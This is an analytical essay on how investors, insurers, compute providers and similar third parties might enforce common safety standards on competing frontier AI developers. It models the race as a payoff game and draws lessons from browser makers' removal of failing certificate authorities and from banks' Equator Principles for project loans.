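# Enforcing common AI safety standards through investors, insurers and compute providers

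## Third parties as enforcers when rivals cannot agree

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete hard, and each has reason to worry that time spent on safety testing will help a rival get ahead. They also depend on outsiders, often the same ones, including chipmakers, cloud companies that rent out data centres, investors and insurers. Any of these could attach a safety condition to what it provides, meaning a requirement about safe conduct that a developer must meet to keep receiving it. A firm that does this is a third-party enforcer, as distinct from a government or a rival developer.

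Third parties have tried to enforce standards in other industries. Browser makers police the companies that vouch for websites' identity, banks attach environmental terms to loans for large projects, and insurers inspect nuclear plants. The results vary a lot, and much of the variation comes from the incentives of the regulated company and the enforcer.

### The race as a payoff table

In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, can each do their safety work properly or cut corners. If both are careful, each earns $10 billion. Cutting corners gains a developer $0.5 billion, from the testing it skips and the customers it wins by shipping early. This costs the rival $1.5 billion, partly in lost customers and partly because an accident at one AI company hurts them all.

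| Profits in $ billion | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 10.0, B 10.0 | A 8.5, B 10.5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 10.5, B 8.5 | A 9.0, B 9.0 |

If A expects B to cut corners, A gets 8.5 by staying careful and 9.0 by cutting corners too. If A expects B to be careful, A gets 10.0 by staying careful and 10.5 by cutting corners. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 9.0 each, when they could have had 10.0 by staying careful. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called this race to the bottom a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each believes it gains more by defecting.

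In the table, A cuts corners whatever it expects B to do, but real players seem to care a good deal about what the other side does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people in paired races. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The researchers varied the maximum setback risk and predicted that players would choose Safe more often when it was higher, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%.

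The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect of race position was less certain than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant in one full specification but not in another. These results come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed, and people playing a game for an hour may behave differently from a corporate board. The evidence is modest but consistent with the worry.

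Rivals don't always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state of play. When it is high, the firms pace themselves without anyone forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect.

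Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let α − β be the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. For two firms level with each other and with safety, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the effective hazard is at least the profit growth they give up by slowing to safety's speed, (1 − g)(α − β).

A developer that fears for its own survival may act safely without outside pressure. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, not harm to everyone else, so at some levels of risk racing is in the firms' interest but not the public's. Pacing is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An outsider able to monitor progress at both firms would help with this problem.

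### What a common supplier changes

Now suppose A and B rent their computing power from the same company, and that company threatens to cut off any developer it catches cutting corners. A cut-off would cost a developer $5 billion. The chance that the supplier both catches the offender and follows through is 20%, so cutting corners now carries an expected cost of $1 billion. (This ignores whatever business one developer would pick up if the other lost its supply.)

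| Expected profits in $ billion | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 10.0, B 10.0 | A 8.5, B 9.5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 9.5, B 8.5 | A 8.0, B 8.0 |

Being careful is now the better choice for both A and B, whatever the other does. Each earns $10 billion, more than in the unrestrained race, so they might quietly welcome a condition that neither would have adopted alone. If the threat works, the supplier never has to carry it out.

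The result depends on the condition applying to both A and B. If B has its own data centres and only A rents, A stays careful while B cuts corners, and the outcome is 8.5 for A and 10.5 for B. A is then worse off than in the free-for-all. This is a current problem because the largest developers are working to reduce their dependence on outside suppliers.

### Anthropic on acting alone

Anthropic's public position resembles that of a developer faced with the first table. On October 26, 2026, it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks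 to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If any developer were going to bear the cost of caution on its own, Anthropic would be a natural candidate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors with access like an employee's, but wants the rest of its plan for "pacing the frontier" to apply across the industry or not at all. This is a commentator's summary, not the company's wording, but it fits what the company had already published.

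*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the plan. Pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Anthropic committed to the first step, the evaluators, on its own. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs coordination between governments worldwide.

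In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" because it would mostly change who is in front. It also described the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause as enormous, because whoever carries on could take the lead.

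Critics see this as convenient. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a hostile newsletter essay, Anthropic dropped an earlier pause commitment from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more interesting objection that a leading company that stopped would startle governments, which can change the payoffs for everyone. The post's example is the German cybersecurity chief, who called for a national AI safety institute after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. The objection has some merit, because the payoff table holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and a dramatic enough gesture might change that behaviour. But pausing would be a gamble on how politicians react, and a company that lost the gamble would end up in the 8.5 corner of the table.

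Anthropic has since gone somewhat beyond its first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary first steps towards a proposed set of legal rules, and argues that good practice spreads through "market-like forces". In its main example, recruitment, Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. This is already a mild form of third-party enforcement, in which job candidates withhold their labour.

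Rivals don't sign a deal partly because they don't trust each other and partly because US antitrust law may forbid it. A court could treat a joint pause as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and Felstead notes that courts condemn such agreements without hearing the justification. These obstacles make enforcement by a third party appealing.

### Intermediaries and gatekeepers

Political scientists have a standard model for this kind of third party, the regulator–intermediary–target model. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) starts from the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules for a target, and adds an intermediary between the two. The intermediary might supply expertise, help put the rules into practice, monitor the target or build trust between the parties. An auditor who certifies that a factory meets an emissions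 rule is one example. The regulator need not be a public body. AAPSS (2017), the academy whose journal published the paper, describes the model as covering regulation well beyond agencies and the state.

A gatekeeper is a narrower thing: a private party that can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs that others commit, as it sometimes does with the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. Kraakman's answer had four conditions:

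1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the law can practicably impose on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack enough private incentive to stop it by themselves.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Whether AI meets the first condition is debatable. Penalties can fail because the wrongdoer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign of the traditional form of this problem among major AI developers, and puts more weight on competitive pressure and on how one company's safety research benefits the others. But courts must also be able to identify who is responsible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points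 out that developers have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

On the second condition, some private incentive exists. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI provider's model and bear costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider profits from making one. However, the paper mostly leaves aside competition between providers, and the amount a customer will pay for safety reflects only its own losses, not other people's.

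The third condition looks like the hardest to meet for AI. A cloud company that refuses to serve a developer achieves little if another quickly takes the contract.

Kraakman was writing about duties that the law imposes, and his second condition is that the third party lacks a private incentive to enforce the rule. If no law compels a chipmaker to police its customers, it needs that incentive, so it matters a great deal whose rule the third party is applying.

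Suppose Congress ordered cloud companies to refuse service to any frontier developer that lacked an outside safety audit. The cloud company would then be an intermediary in the full sense, applying a government rule under threat of a government penalty. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes US regulators already using firms this way. They require a firm to write inspection rights into its contracts and to pressure or punish business partners who break the rules. Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme creates a large area of "unaccountable authority".

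If the cloud company instead writes the same audit requirement into its own terms of service, the clause may look identical to the developer, but the cloud company is now both regulator and intermediary. It can act without waiting for Congress, but it can also waive the rule for its biggest customer or drop it next quarter without facing a government fine.

### Two inequalities

The developer's side comes down to one comparison. It complies when

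**p × L > C**

where p is the probability that the third party detects a violation and withdraws, L is what the withdrawal would cost the developer, and C is the cost of complying, including any sales lost to a faster rival.

If compliance costs a developer $500 million and the withdrawal of third parties would cost it $5 billion, the developer breaks even when the probability of withdrawal is 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $250 million, so the developer does better by cutting corners. At 20%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer complies.

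L stands for leverage, the amount the developer would lose after allowing for any substitutes it could find. If a second supplier could cover most of the shortfall and cut the loss to $2 billion, the expected loss would be only $400 million even at a 20% probability, and complying would no longer save the developer money.

The probability hides a second decision, because a third party that detects a violation still has to act on it. A 20% chance might be a 40% chance of detection times a 50% chance that the third party follows through. Whether it follows through depends on its own sum. It enforces when

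**H > R**

where H is the harm it avoids by enforcing and R is the revenue it gives up.

H counts only harm to the third party itself. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion from a developer, an accident would cost the company $10 billion in damages and lost business, and enforcing would cut the chance of that accident by two percentage points. Enforcing would avoid $200 million of expected harm but forgo $1 billion, so the company would not enforce, however bad the accident might be for everyone else. If computing power were so scarce that other customers were waiting for the same machines, and losing the developer cost only $100 million, the company would enforce. A chip shortage could therefore make private enforcement more likely.

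### Five questions for every case

1. **Does the target depend on the third party?** This sets L. What counts is the loss that remains once the developer has found the best available replacement.
2. **Can the third party see violations?** A lender that reads an annual report and an inspector with a desk in the building have very different chances of catching anything.
3. **Does it gain by enforcing?** Its gain might come from avoiding a payout, a lawsuit, a government penalty or damage to its own product, and it has to outweigh the lost business.
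4. **Do its competitors hold the same line?** If they don't, the target moves its custom, the strict firm loses the revenue, and the risk stays where it was.
5. **Is there a clear standard?** A supplier that can't say what counts as a violation will struggle to justify withdrawing over one. Vagueness also punishes the careful: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that without credible outside audits, responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost.

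## Browser makers and failing certificate authorities

Since 2011, browser makers have shut several certificate authorities out of the web's security system for breaking its safety rules, usually without an order from a court or regulator. This is probably the best working example of third-party enforcement. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft have enforced roughly the same standards even though their browsers compete.

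### How a website proves who it is

When you visit your bank's website, your browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a digital file that ties its web address to an encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. According to MK's *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*, roughly a hundred authorities issue signatures that every major browser accepts automatically.

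Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, called a root store because it holds their master or "root" certificates. An authority normally uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign the certificates of individual websites. The browser follows the chain of signatures until it reaches a root in the store. If it can't reach one, it shows the visitor a full-page warning.

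Any certificate authority that browsers trust can vouch for any website. A thief who steals the keys of a small authority in one country can impersonate Google to users everywhere, so the whole system is about as secure as its least careful authority.

Websites buy certificates so that their visitors don't see warnings. A certificate that works in Firefox and Safari but not in Chrome is nearly worthless to an online shop, even if it is free, because dozens of other authorities sell ones that work everywhere. An authority removed from a major root store therefore loses its business in public web certificates. It can still issue certificates for companies' internal networks or resell another authority's, but only Google can let it back into Chrome, which gives Google more leverage than most suppliers have.

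### From rulebook to removal

Enforcement starts with published rules. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to follow an industry rulebook called the Baseline Requirements, and adds stricter terms. Google also applies a general test of whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

Outside auditors then check each authority at least once a year, with no gaps in coverage from the day it generates its keys. The authority hires and pays the auditor, which is a weakness.

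When something goes wrong, the authority has to report it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, "regardless of perceived impact". Browser staff and outsiders ask questions there, and the authority has to answer them. If it misses a required follow-up, such as revoking faulty certificates on time, it must file a second report about that. Over a few years, these reports build up a public record, which browser makers cite when they remove an authority.

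Self-reporting only works if the authority can't hide much. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers developed after the 2011 DigiNotar case, deals with this problem. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a draft of it to a public log. Cryptography makes it possible to detect anyone deleting or altering entries later.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which travels with the certificate.
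3. Chrome and the other main browsers reject certificates that lack such timestamps.
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody asked for.

A certificate authority that wrongly issues a certificate for a domain must either publish the evidence or produce a certificate that the main browsers won't accept. This makes detection much more likely, and it takes little work from the browser makers because people around the world do the searching.

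The timestamps also let browser makers remove an authority gradually. Google can announce that Chrome will accept an authority's certificates only if a log recorded them by a certain date, and will show warnings for later ones. Sites can keep using older certificates until they expire, which gives them months to find another supplier. The log's dates are more reliable than the authority's own. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get round an earlier deadline.

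Browser makers withdraw trust in stages from an authority they no longer consider reliable. If an attacker could already be using the authority's keys, they block the affected certificates at once.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for any google.com address. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the browser makers. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, traced that certificate's use to around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, where someone was apparently reading people's Gmail.

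The fraud came out in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the genuine keys for Google's sites. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for many of its services, and Mozilla at first exempted those certificates at the government's request. Mozilla withdrew the exemption a few days later, once it was clear that the intruder might also have reached the part of the company that issued them.

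Symantec was a much bigger target, with more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015 by Google's count. That year Google found in the transparency logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said they were internal tests. In March 2017 Google's engineers alleged that Symantec and its partners had failed to check at least 30,000 certificates properly over several years. Symantec disputed this and put the number at 127.

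Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates because ending it at once would have broken too many websites. From April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it rejected all certificates from Symantec's old systems. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Symantec therefore got a decent price for the failing authority, and the people who had broken the rules no longer ran it.

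Entrust's removal in 2024 followed repeated compliance failures rather than a break-in. According to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024), Google pointed to several years of incident reports that had "eroded confidence" in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity. Mozilla had published its own findings on Entrust a month earlier, in May. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) describes one recurring failure as extremely delayed revocations. An authority that finds faulty certificates must cancel them within days, even though this annoys the customers who use them, and Entrust had put those customers' wishes ahead of the deadline.

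Google first chose October 31, 2024 as the last day for new Entrust certificates, then moved it to November 11. Apple chose November 15 and Mozilla November 30. SSL2BUY, a certificate reseller, reports that Entrust stopped acting as a root authority and began working through another, SSL.com. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, whose page on the removal had invited Entrust's customers to switch.

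### The removals of 2025 and 2026

On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary after July 31. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a specialist blog post, describes "a weary nod of recognition" at the news and criticizes some certificate authorities for never learning.

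Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, lost its place in Chrome over a rule about how authorities organise their certificates. Since June 15, 2026, Google has required that roots in its store be used only for websites, and not for other purposes such as electronic signatures. In its incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company admits that it ignored Google's requests for comment on two drafts of the policy and a later question about its progress. It had twice confirmed in surveys that it intended to comply. Google told the company on July 10 that it was in breach and set September 30 as the cut-off. Firmaprofesional did not contest the decision, and by the end of August it was issuing all its public web certificates through DigiCert.

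The eMudhra case of October 2026 moved much faster. A security researcher found that the keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority, were so badly generated that anyone could work them out. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) warned that this let attackers impersonate any website. According to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026), Google received the report at 18:05 UTC on October 17 and blocked the affected web certificates in Chrome 100 minutes later. Mozilla recorded its own report at 20:06 and had blocked them in Firefox by 22:59. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20.

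On October 22 eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the public web certificate business. In its defence, the company said it had revoked the affected authorities within 14 hours and had suffered no breach, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The business brought in only about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, but Malik's *eMudhra to exit SSL/TLS certification business following security vulnerability, shares plummet* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell 20%. This was presumably because its other products also depend on customers' trust.

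eMudhra's voluntary exit didn't settle the matter. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google's Chrome Root Program complained that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled its other keys. Google had already removed one of eMudhra's two roots, and now set November 16 as the cut-off for new certificates under the other. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft also withdrew its trust and that the certificates of another eight eMudhra authorities were revoked.

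The response was impressive, but the detection was poor. eMudhra had created the faulty keys in April 2025, and the certificates that revealed the fault were public for about 18 months, which should have included at least one annual audit. The transparency logs showed no certificates issued with the weak keys, so users of the main browsers were probably safe. But a lot of other software doesn't check the logs and was vulnerable until it was updated, and nobody knows whether attackers exploited it before then.

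### Why competing browsers acted alike

A browser maker loses very little by removing a certificate authority, because authorities aren't its customers, whereas a cloud company would lose a large customer by cutting off a frontier developer. Removing a failing authority also makes the browser safer for its own users, whose email an attacker might otherwise read.

The main drawback of dropping a certificate authority is that websites using it break. People who can't reach their bank may blame the browser and install another one, so the first company to act takes a risk. Suppose 65 of every 100 visitors to an online shop use Chrome and 3 use Firefox. If Mozilla alone drops the shop's authority, the shop loses at most 3 visitors and might just tell them to use Chrome. If Google drops it, the shop could lose 65 and will switch to another authority the same day. After the shop switches, Mozilla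 and Apple can drop the old authority too without breaking the shop's site for anyone.

The maker of the largest browser can therefore be the first to stop trusting a failing certificate authority without losing too much, and the other browser makers can follow with little loss. They would also gain nothing by continuing to trust it, since no authority pays them to do so.

It helps that the browser makers all look at the same evidence. Besides Bugzilla, they use the Common CA Database, a shared register of authorities and their audits. *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026) describes a six-week public discussion of requests to add new roots. The browser makers' rules have also converged. Google and Mozilla both retire root keys after 15 years, and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* gives the same removal date as Google, April 15, 2026, for keys created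 in 2006 and 2007. Each company still decides for itself, which carries less antitrust risk than a joint boycott might.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the common standard, known as the Baseline Requirements. These cover matters such as how an authority verifies an applicant and protects its keys. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. The Forum cannot remove authorities, but its requirements make it much less arbitrary to judge that one is failing. Google acknowledges in its policy that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to the requirements.

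Browser makers can impose rules that the CA/Browser Forum has rejected. In 2019 most certificate authorities voted against cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. The following year Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates, Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the authorities complied.

### Too big to remove?

Symantec's size didn't stop browser makers from distrusting its certificates, but it did win the company well over a year of delay and a buyer. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed its final cut-off because more than 1% of the top million websites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates. Small authorities can't expect that much time; Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock got two months.

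DigiCert, now one of the largest commercial authorities, also has to follow Google's rules. In *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), DigiCert told customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on July 1, 2026, under the same rule that affected Firmaprofesional. In November DigiCert began moving all its brands, including GeoTrust and Thawte, which it had bought from Symantec, to new roots by default. Setting terms for an authority this large is easier than expelling it. Nobody has tried to expel Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues more certificates than anyone else, and I doubt that any browser maker could do it quickly.

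Google is making such removals less disruptive, though. From March 2027, every authority on its list of trusted authorities must offer automatic issuing and renewal of certificates. A site that renews its certificates by software can change authority by editing a few settings, which weakens an authority's main defence, that it is too big to remove. AI companies' customers and suppliers have no similarly easy way to switch.

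### Power without appeal

Three or four browser makers can put a certificate authority anywhere in the world out of business by no longer trusting its certificates. Google reserves the right to withdraw trust at its "sole discretion", and it also runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it polices its competitors. An authority that loses trust has no tribunal to appeal to. Competition between browsers offers little protection, because an authority needs all the big browsers to trust it and losing any one of them can ruin it.

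The penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, according to EconoTimes. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government websites had stopped loading securely. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites whose authorities use a certain type of key. The sites' operators therefore face a deadline set by a company they may never have dealt with.

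The main reply is that the process is unusually open. Authorities see draft rules months ahead and can comment, the evidence against them is public, and removal normally comes after repeated chances to improve. Companies that disagree with Google can also set their own computers to keep trusting a removed root. I think this answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well but the conflict of interest poorly, since all publicity can do is embarrass Google if it treats its own authority gently.

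### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

European lawmakers instead took some of the power back. Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity and related services, as revised in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which are issued by authorities that an EU member state supervises. Browsers must also display the owner's identity from the certificate, and nobody may impose mandatory requirements on these certificates beyond those in the regulation. Supporters could reasonably object to a company in California overruling a European public supervisor.

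In 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the near-final text. They feared that a government could intercept web traffic through a certificate authority it influenced, and that browser makers would be unable to remove that authority.

As an exception, the final law lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of identified certificates. They must then notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

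DigiNotar and eMudhra would fit this exception easily. Entrust would fit less easily, because the case against it rested on years of sloppy conduct rather than on a particular set of compromised certificates. The supervisor that judges the browser maker's concerns may also have approved the certificate authority.

The law's defenders point out that its preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure web traffic. ETSI, a European standards body, has described a technical way to use that freedom. A site can have an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified one that only proves the owner's identity. A browser maker could then distrust an authority for encryption while still displaying the identity it vouches for, and most of the researchers' fears would no longer apply.

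So far the law hasn't visibly stopped Google from removing EU certificate authorities. Google phased out two EU companies, Netlock and Firmaprofesional, after the revised regulation took effect in May 2024. Firmaprofesional accepted its removal, however, so its case didn't test what would happen if a European authority resisted with its government's backing.

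## Banks and the Equator Principles

Banks have tried to enforce common rules since 2003 through the Equator Principles, under which 126 financial institutions promise not to fund large projects that break a shared set of environmental and social rules. Common rules are harder to enforce in lending than in web security, because a company building a dam only needs enough banks to fund one loan, while a certificate authority needs every major browser to accept it. The Principles have changed loan contracts, but it's doubtful that they have prevented much harm.

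### Loans that depend on one project

In project finance, the companies behind a project (its sponsors) set up a separate company that owns a single mine, pipeline or power plant. That company borrows in its own name and repays the loan from the project's revenue, whereas most companies repay bank loans from all their earnings. If the project fails, the lenders can claim its assets and contracts but have little or no claim on the sponsors (Cojoianu, Faour and colleagues, 2026, *Project financing in vanishing forests*).

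Lenders have a financial reason to worry about environmental and social failures. A mine that poisons a river may lose its permit, and a blockade by local people may delay a new mine's opening. On a $600 million loan at 7%, a year's delay means $42 million of interest comes due before the mine has any revenue to pay it. Clean-up claims can also rank ahead of the bank's debt, according to *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues.

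But this only covers harm that threatens repayment. A mine can ruin a fishing village and still pay its lenders on time. Banks' concern for their reputation also gives them a reason to avoid some of these other harms, and it did a lot to bring the principles about. Amiram and colleagues describe the principles, whose first version Citi drafted, as partly a response to the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group that had been attacking US banks.

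Ten banks from seven countries adopted the principles on June 4, 2003. *The Equator Principles* (2005) records that together they had about 30% of the world market in syndicated project loans, which several banks share. The rules at first applied to projects costing over $50 million, and the banks lowered the threshold to $10 million in 2006.

### What the principles require

The current text, Equator Principles (2020), is the fourth version. It covers project finance for anything costing $10 million or more, and some large corporate loans if most of the money goes to one project. The bank first puts the project in a category:

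- **Category A:** it could do significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented.
- **Category B:** it could do limited harm, mostly at one site, largely reversible and easy to mitigate.
- **Category C:** it should do little or no harm.

For projects in categories A and B, the client has to assess the risks and write a plan for managing them. The standard it must meet depends on the country. In most of the world, the bank applies the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. These cover matters such as wildlife protection and indigenous peoples' rights. In 35 "Designated Countries", including the United States, compliance with local law is normally enough. A country qualifies by belonging to the OECD and having a high income, according to the Equator Principles website, and the banks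 don't check how well it protects people.

For every category A project and some in category B, an independent consultant reviews the client's work. The bank then writes the requirements into the loan as covenants, which are contractual promises by the borrower. The principles are addressed to lenders, as Norton Rose Fulbright points out in *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions*, so a borrower has no duties under them until the bank turns them into clauses.

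Public reporting is weaker. Each bank publishes the number of deals it has closed, by category, industry and region, but names a project only if the client agrees. Nedbank, a South African bank, lists ten deals, three of them in category A, in its *2023 Equator Principles report*. It names none of the projects, citing non-disclosure agreements.

### A copper mine, from application to breach

Suppose a company asks a group of Equator banks for $600 million to build a copper mine in Peru, where the IFC standards apply. The mine would displace a village and store toxic waste behind a dam, so the banks put it in category A. The process then goes roughly like this:

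1. The company writes an environmental and social impact assessment and consults the villagers.
2. The independent consultant compares the plans with the IFC standards and finds two gaps. The company hasn't found farmland for the people it will move, and the waste dam needs a second lining.
3. The company and the banks agree an action plan with a date for closing each gap.
4. The banks write the plan into the loan. Their model clauses, in Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014), make permits and a satisfactory consultant's report conditions of the first payment. On a sensitive project, the company may also have to certify its progress before every later payment.
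5. During construction the company reports to the banks at least once a year, the consultant visits the site, and the banks can inspect the company's property and books.

In the second year, the consultant discovers that the company has skipped the second lining. If the contract includes the condition on later payments, the banks can withhold the next one. They also have to work with the company on a remedy and give it a grace period. If the company still hasn't complied when the grace period ends, they can declare a default, which entitles them to cancel the rest of the loan, demand immediate repayment and seize the mine. They don't have to do so, because the principles only say that a bank "reserves the right" to exercise remedies.

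The threat weakens as construction goes on. If the banks stop after paying out $60 million, they risk only that amount. Once they have paid out the whole $600 million, they need the mine's revenue to get their money back, and seizing it might leave them with an idle site worth $250 million. When they compare H with R, they now have to add a possible $350 million loss on the loan to the cost of enforcing, so they will probably offer another grace period. A single strict bank usually can't enforce the terms alone, because syndicated loans generally leave that decision to a majority of lenders by value.

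### Changes in contracts, lending and harm

Amiram and colleagues have the best evidence on contracts. They studied 17,643 loans to US companies between 2001 and 2007, when Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the principles one after another. They compared the change in each bank's loans after it adopted the principles with the change at banks that adopted them later or never did. Because these were ordinary corporate loans, the study tests whether practices from project finance spread to the rest of the bank.

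Among the 1,340 loans with contracts available to read, adoption of the Equator Principles raised the chance of an environmental covenant by about 19 percentage points. The chance of a covenant requiring the borrower to tell the bank about environmental problems rose by 24 percentage points, and the chance of one requiring outside audits rose by 14. The spread, the interest charged above a benchmark rate, fell by about 45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from an average of 213. In an analysis that compared each borrower with itself, the spread fell by only 20 basis points and the statistical evidence was weaker.

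The researchers conclude that banks actively enforce these covenants. After adoption, an environmental covenant was associated with a 39-point increase in the chance that the bank and borrower would renegotiate the loan within three years, and a 24-point increase in the chance of early termination. This is suggestive, but companies renegotiate loans for many reasons, and the data don't show whether an environmental breach was involved.

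Studies of project loans also show differences in price. Power and Tandja-M. (2025), in *The impact of equator principles on project loans*, found that borrowers from Equator banks got lower spreads and attracted more lenders. Cojoianu and colleagues studied 9,037 pairings of projects and loans in 115 countries and found that banks with a policy on ecosystems or species charged more for projects near protected areas. For projects within 200 metres of a protected area, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of arranging banks with such a policy was associated with a 6.6% higher spread. The effect faded beyond 1.5 kilometres, although mining in the Amazon has led to forest loss up to 70 kilometres away.

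For Equator membership itself, the researchers report that pricing near protected areas became much stricter after governments adopted a global biodiversity agreement in December 2022. For projects within 200 metres of a protected area, the same 10-point rise in the share of Equator banks went with a further increase of about 46% in the spread. An effect that large is hard to accept on this evidence, because only about 8% of the loans date from after the agreement and few of those can have been for projects so close to a protected area. The researchers also call the result tentative.

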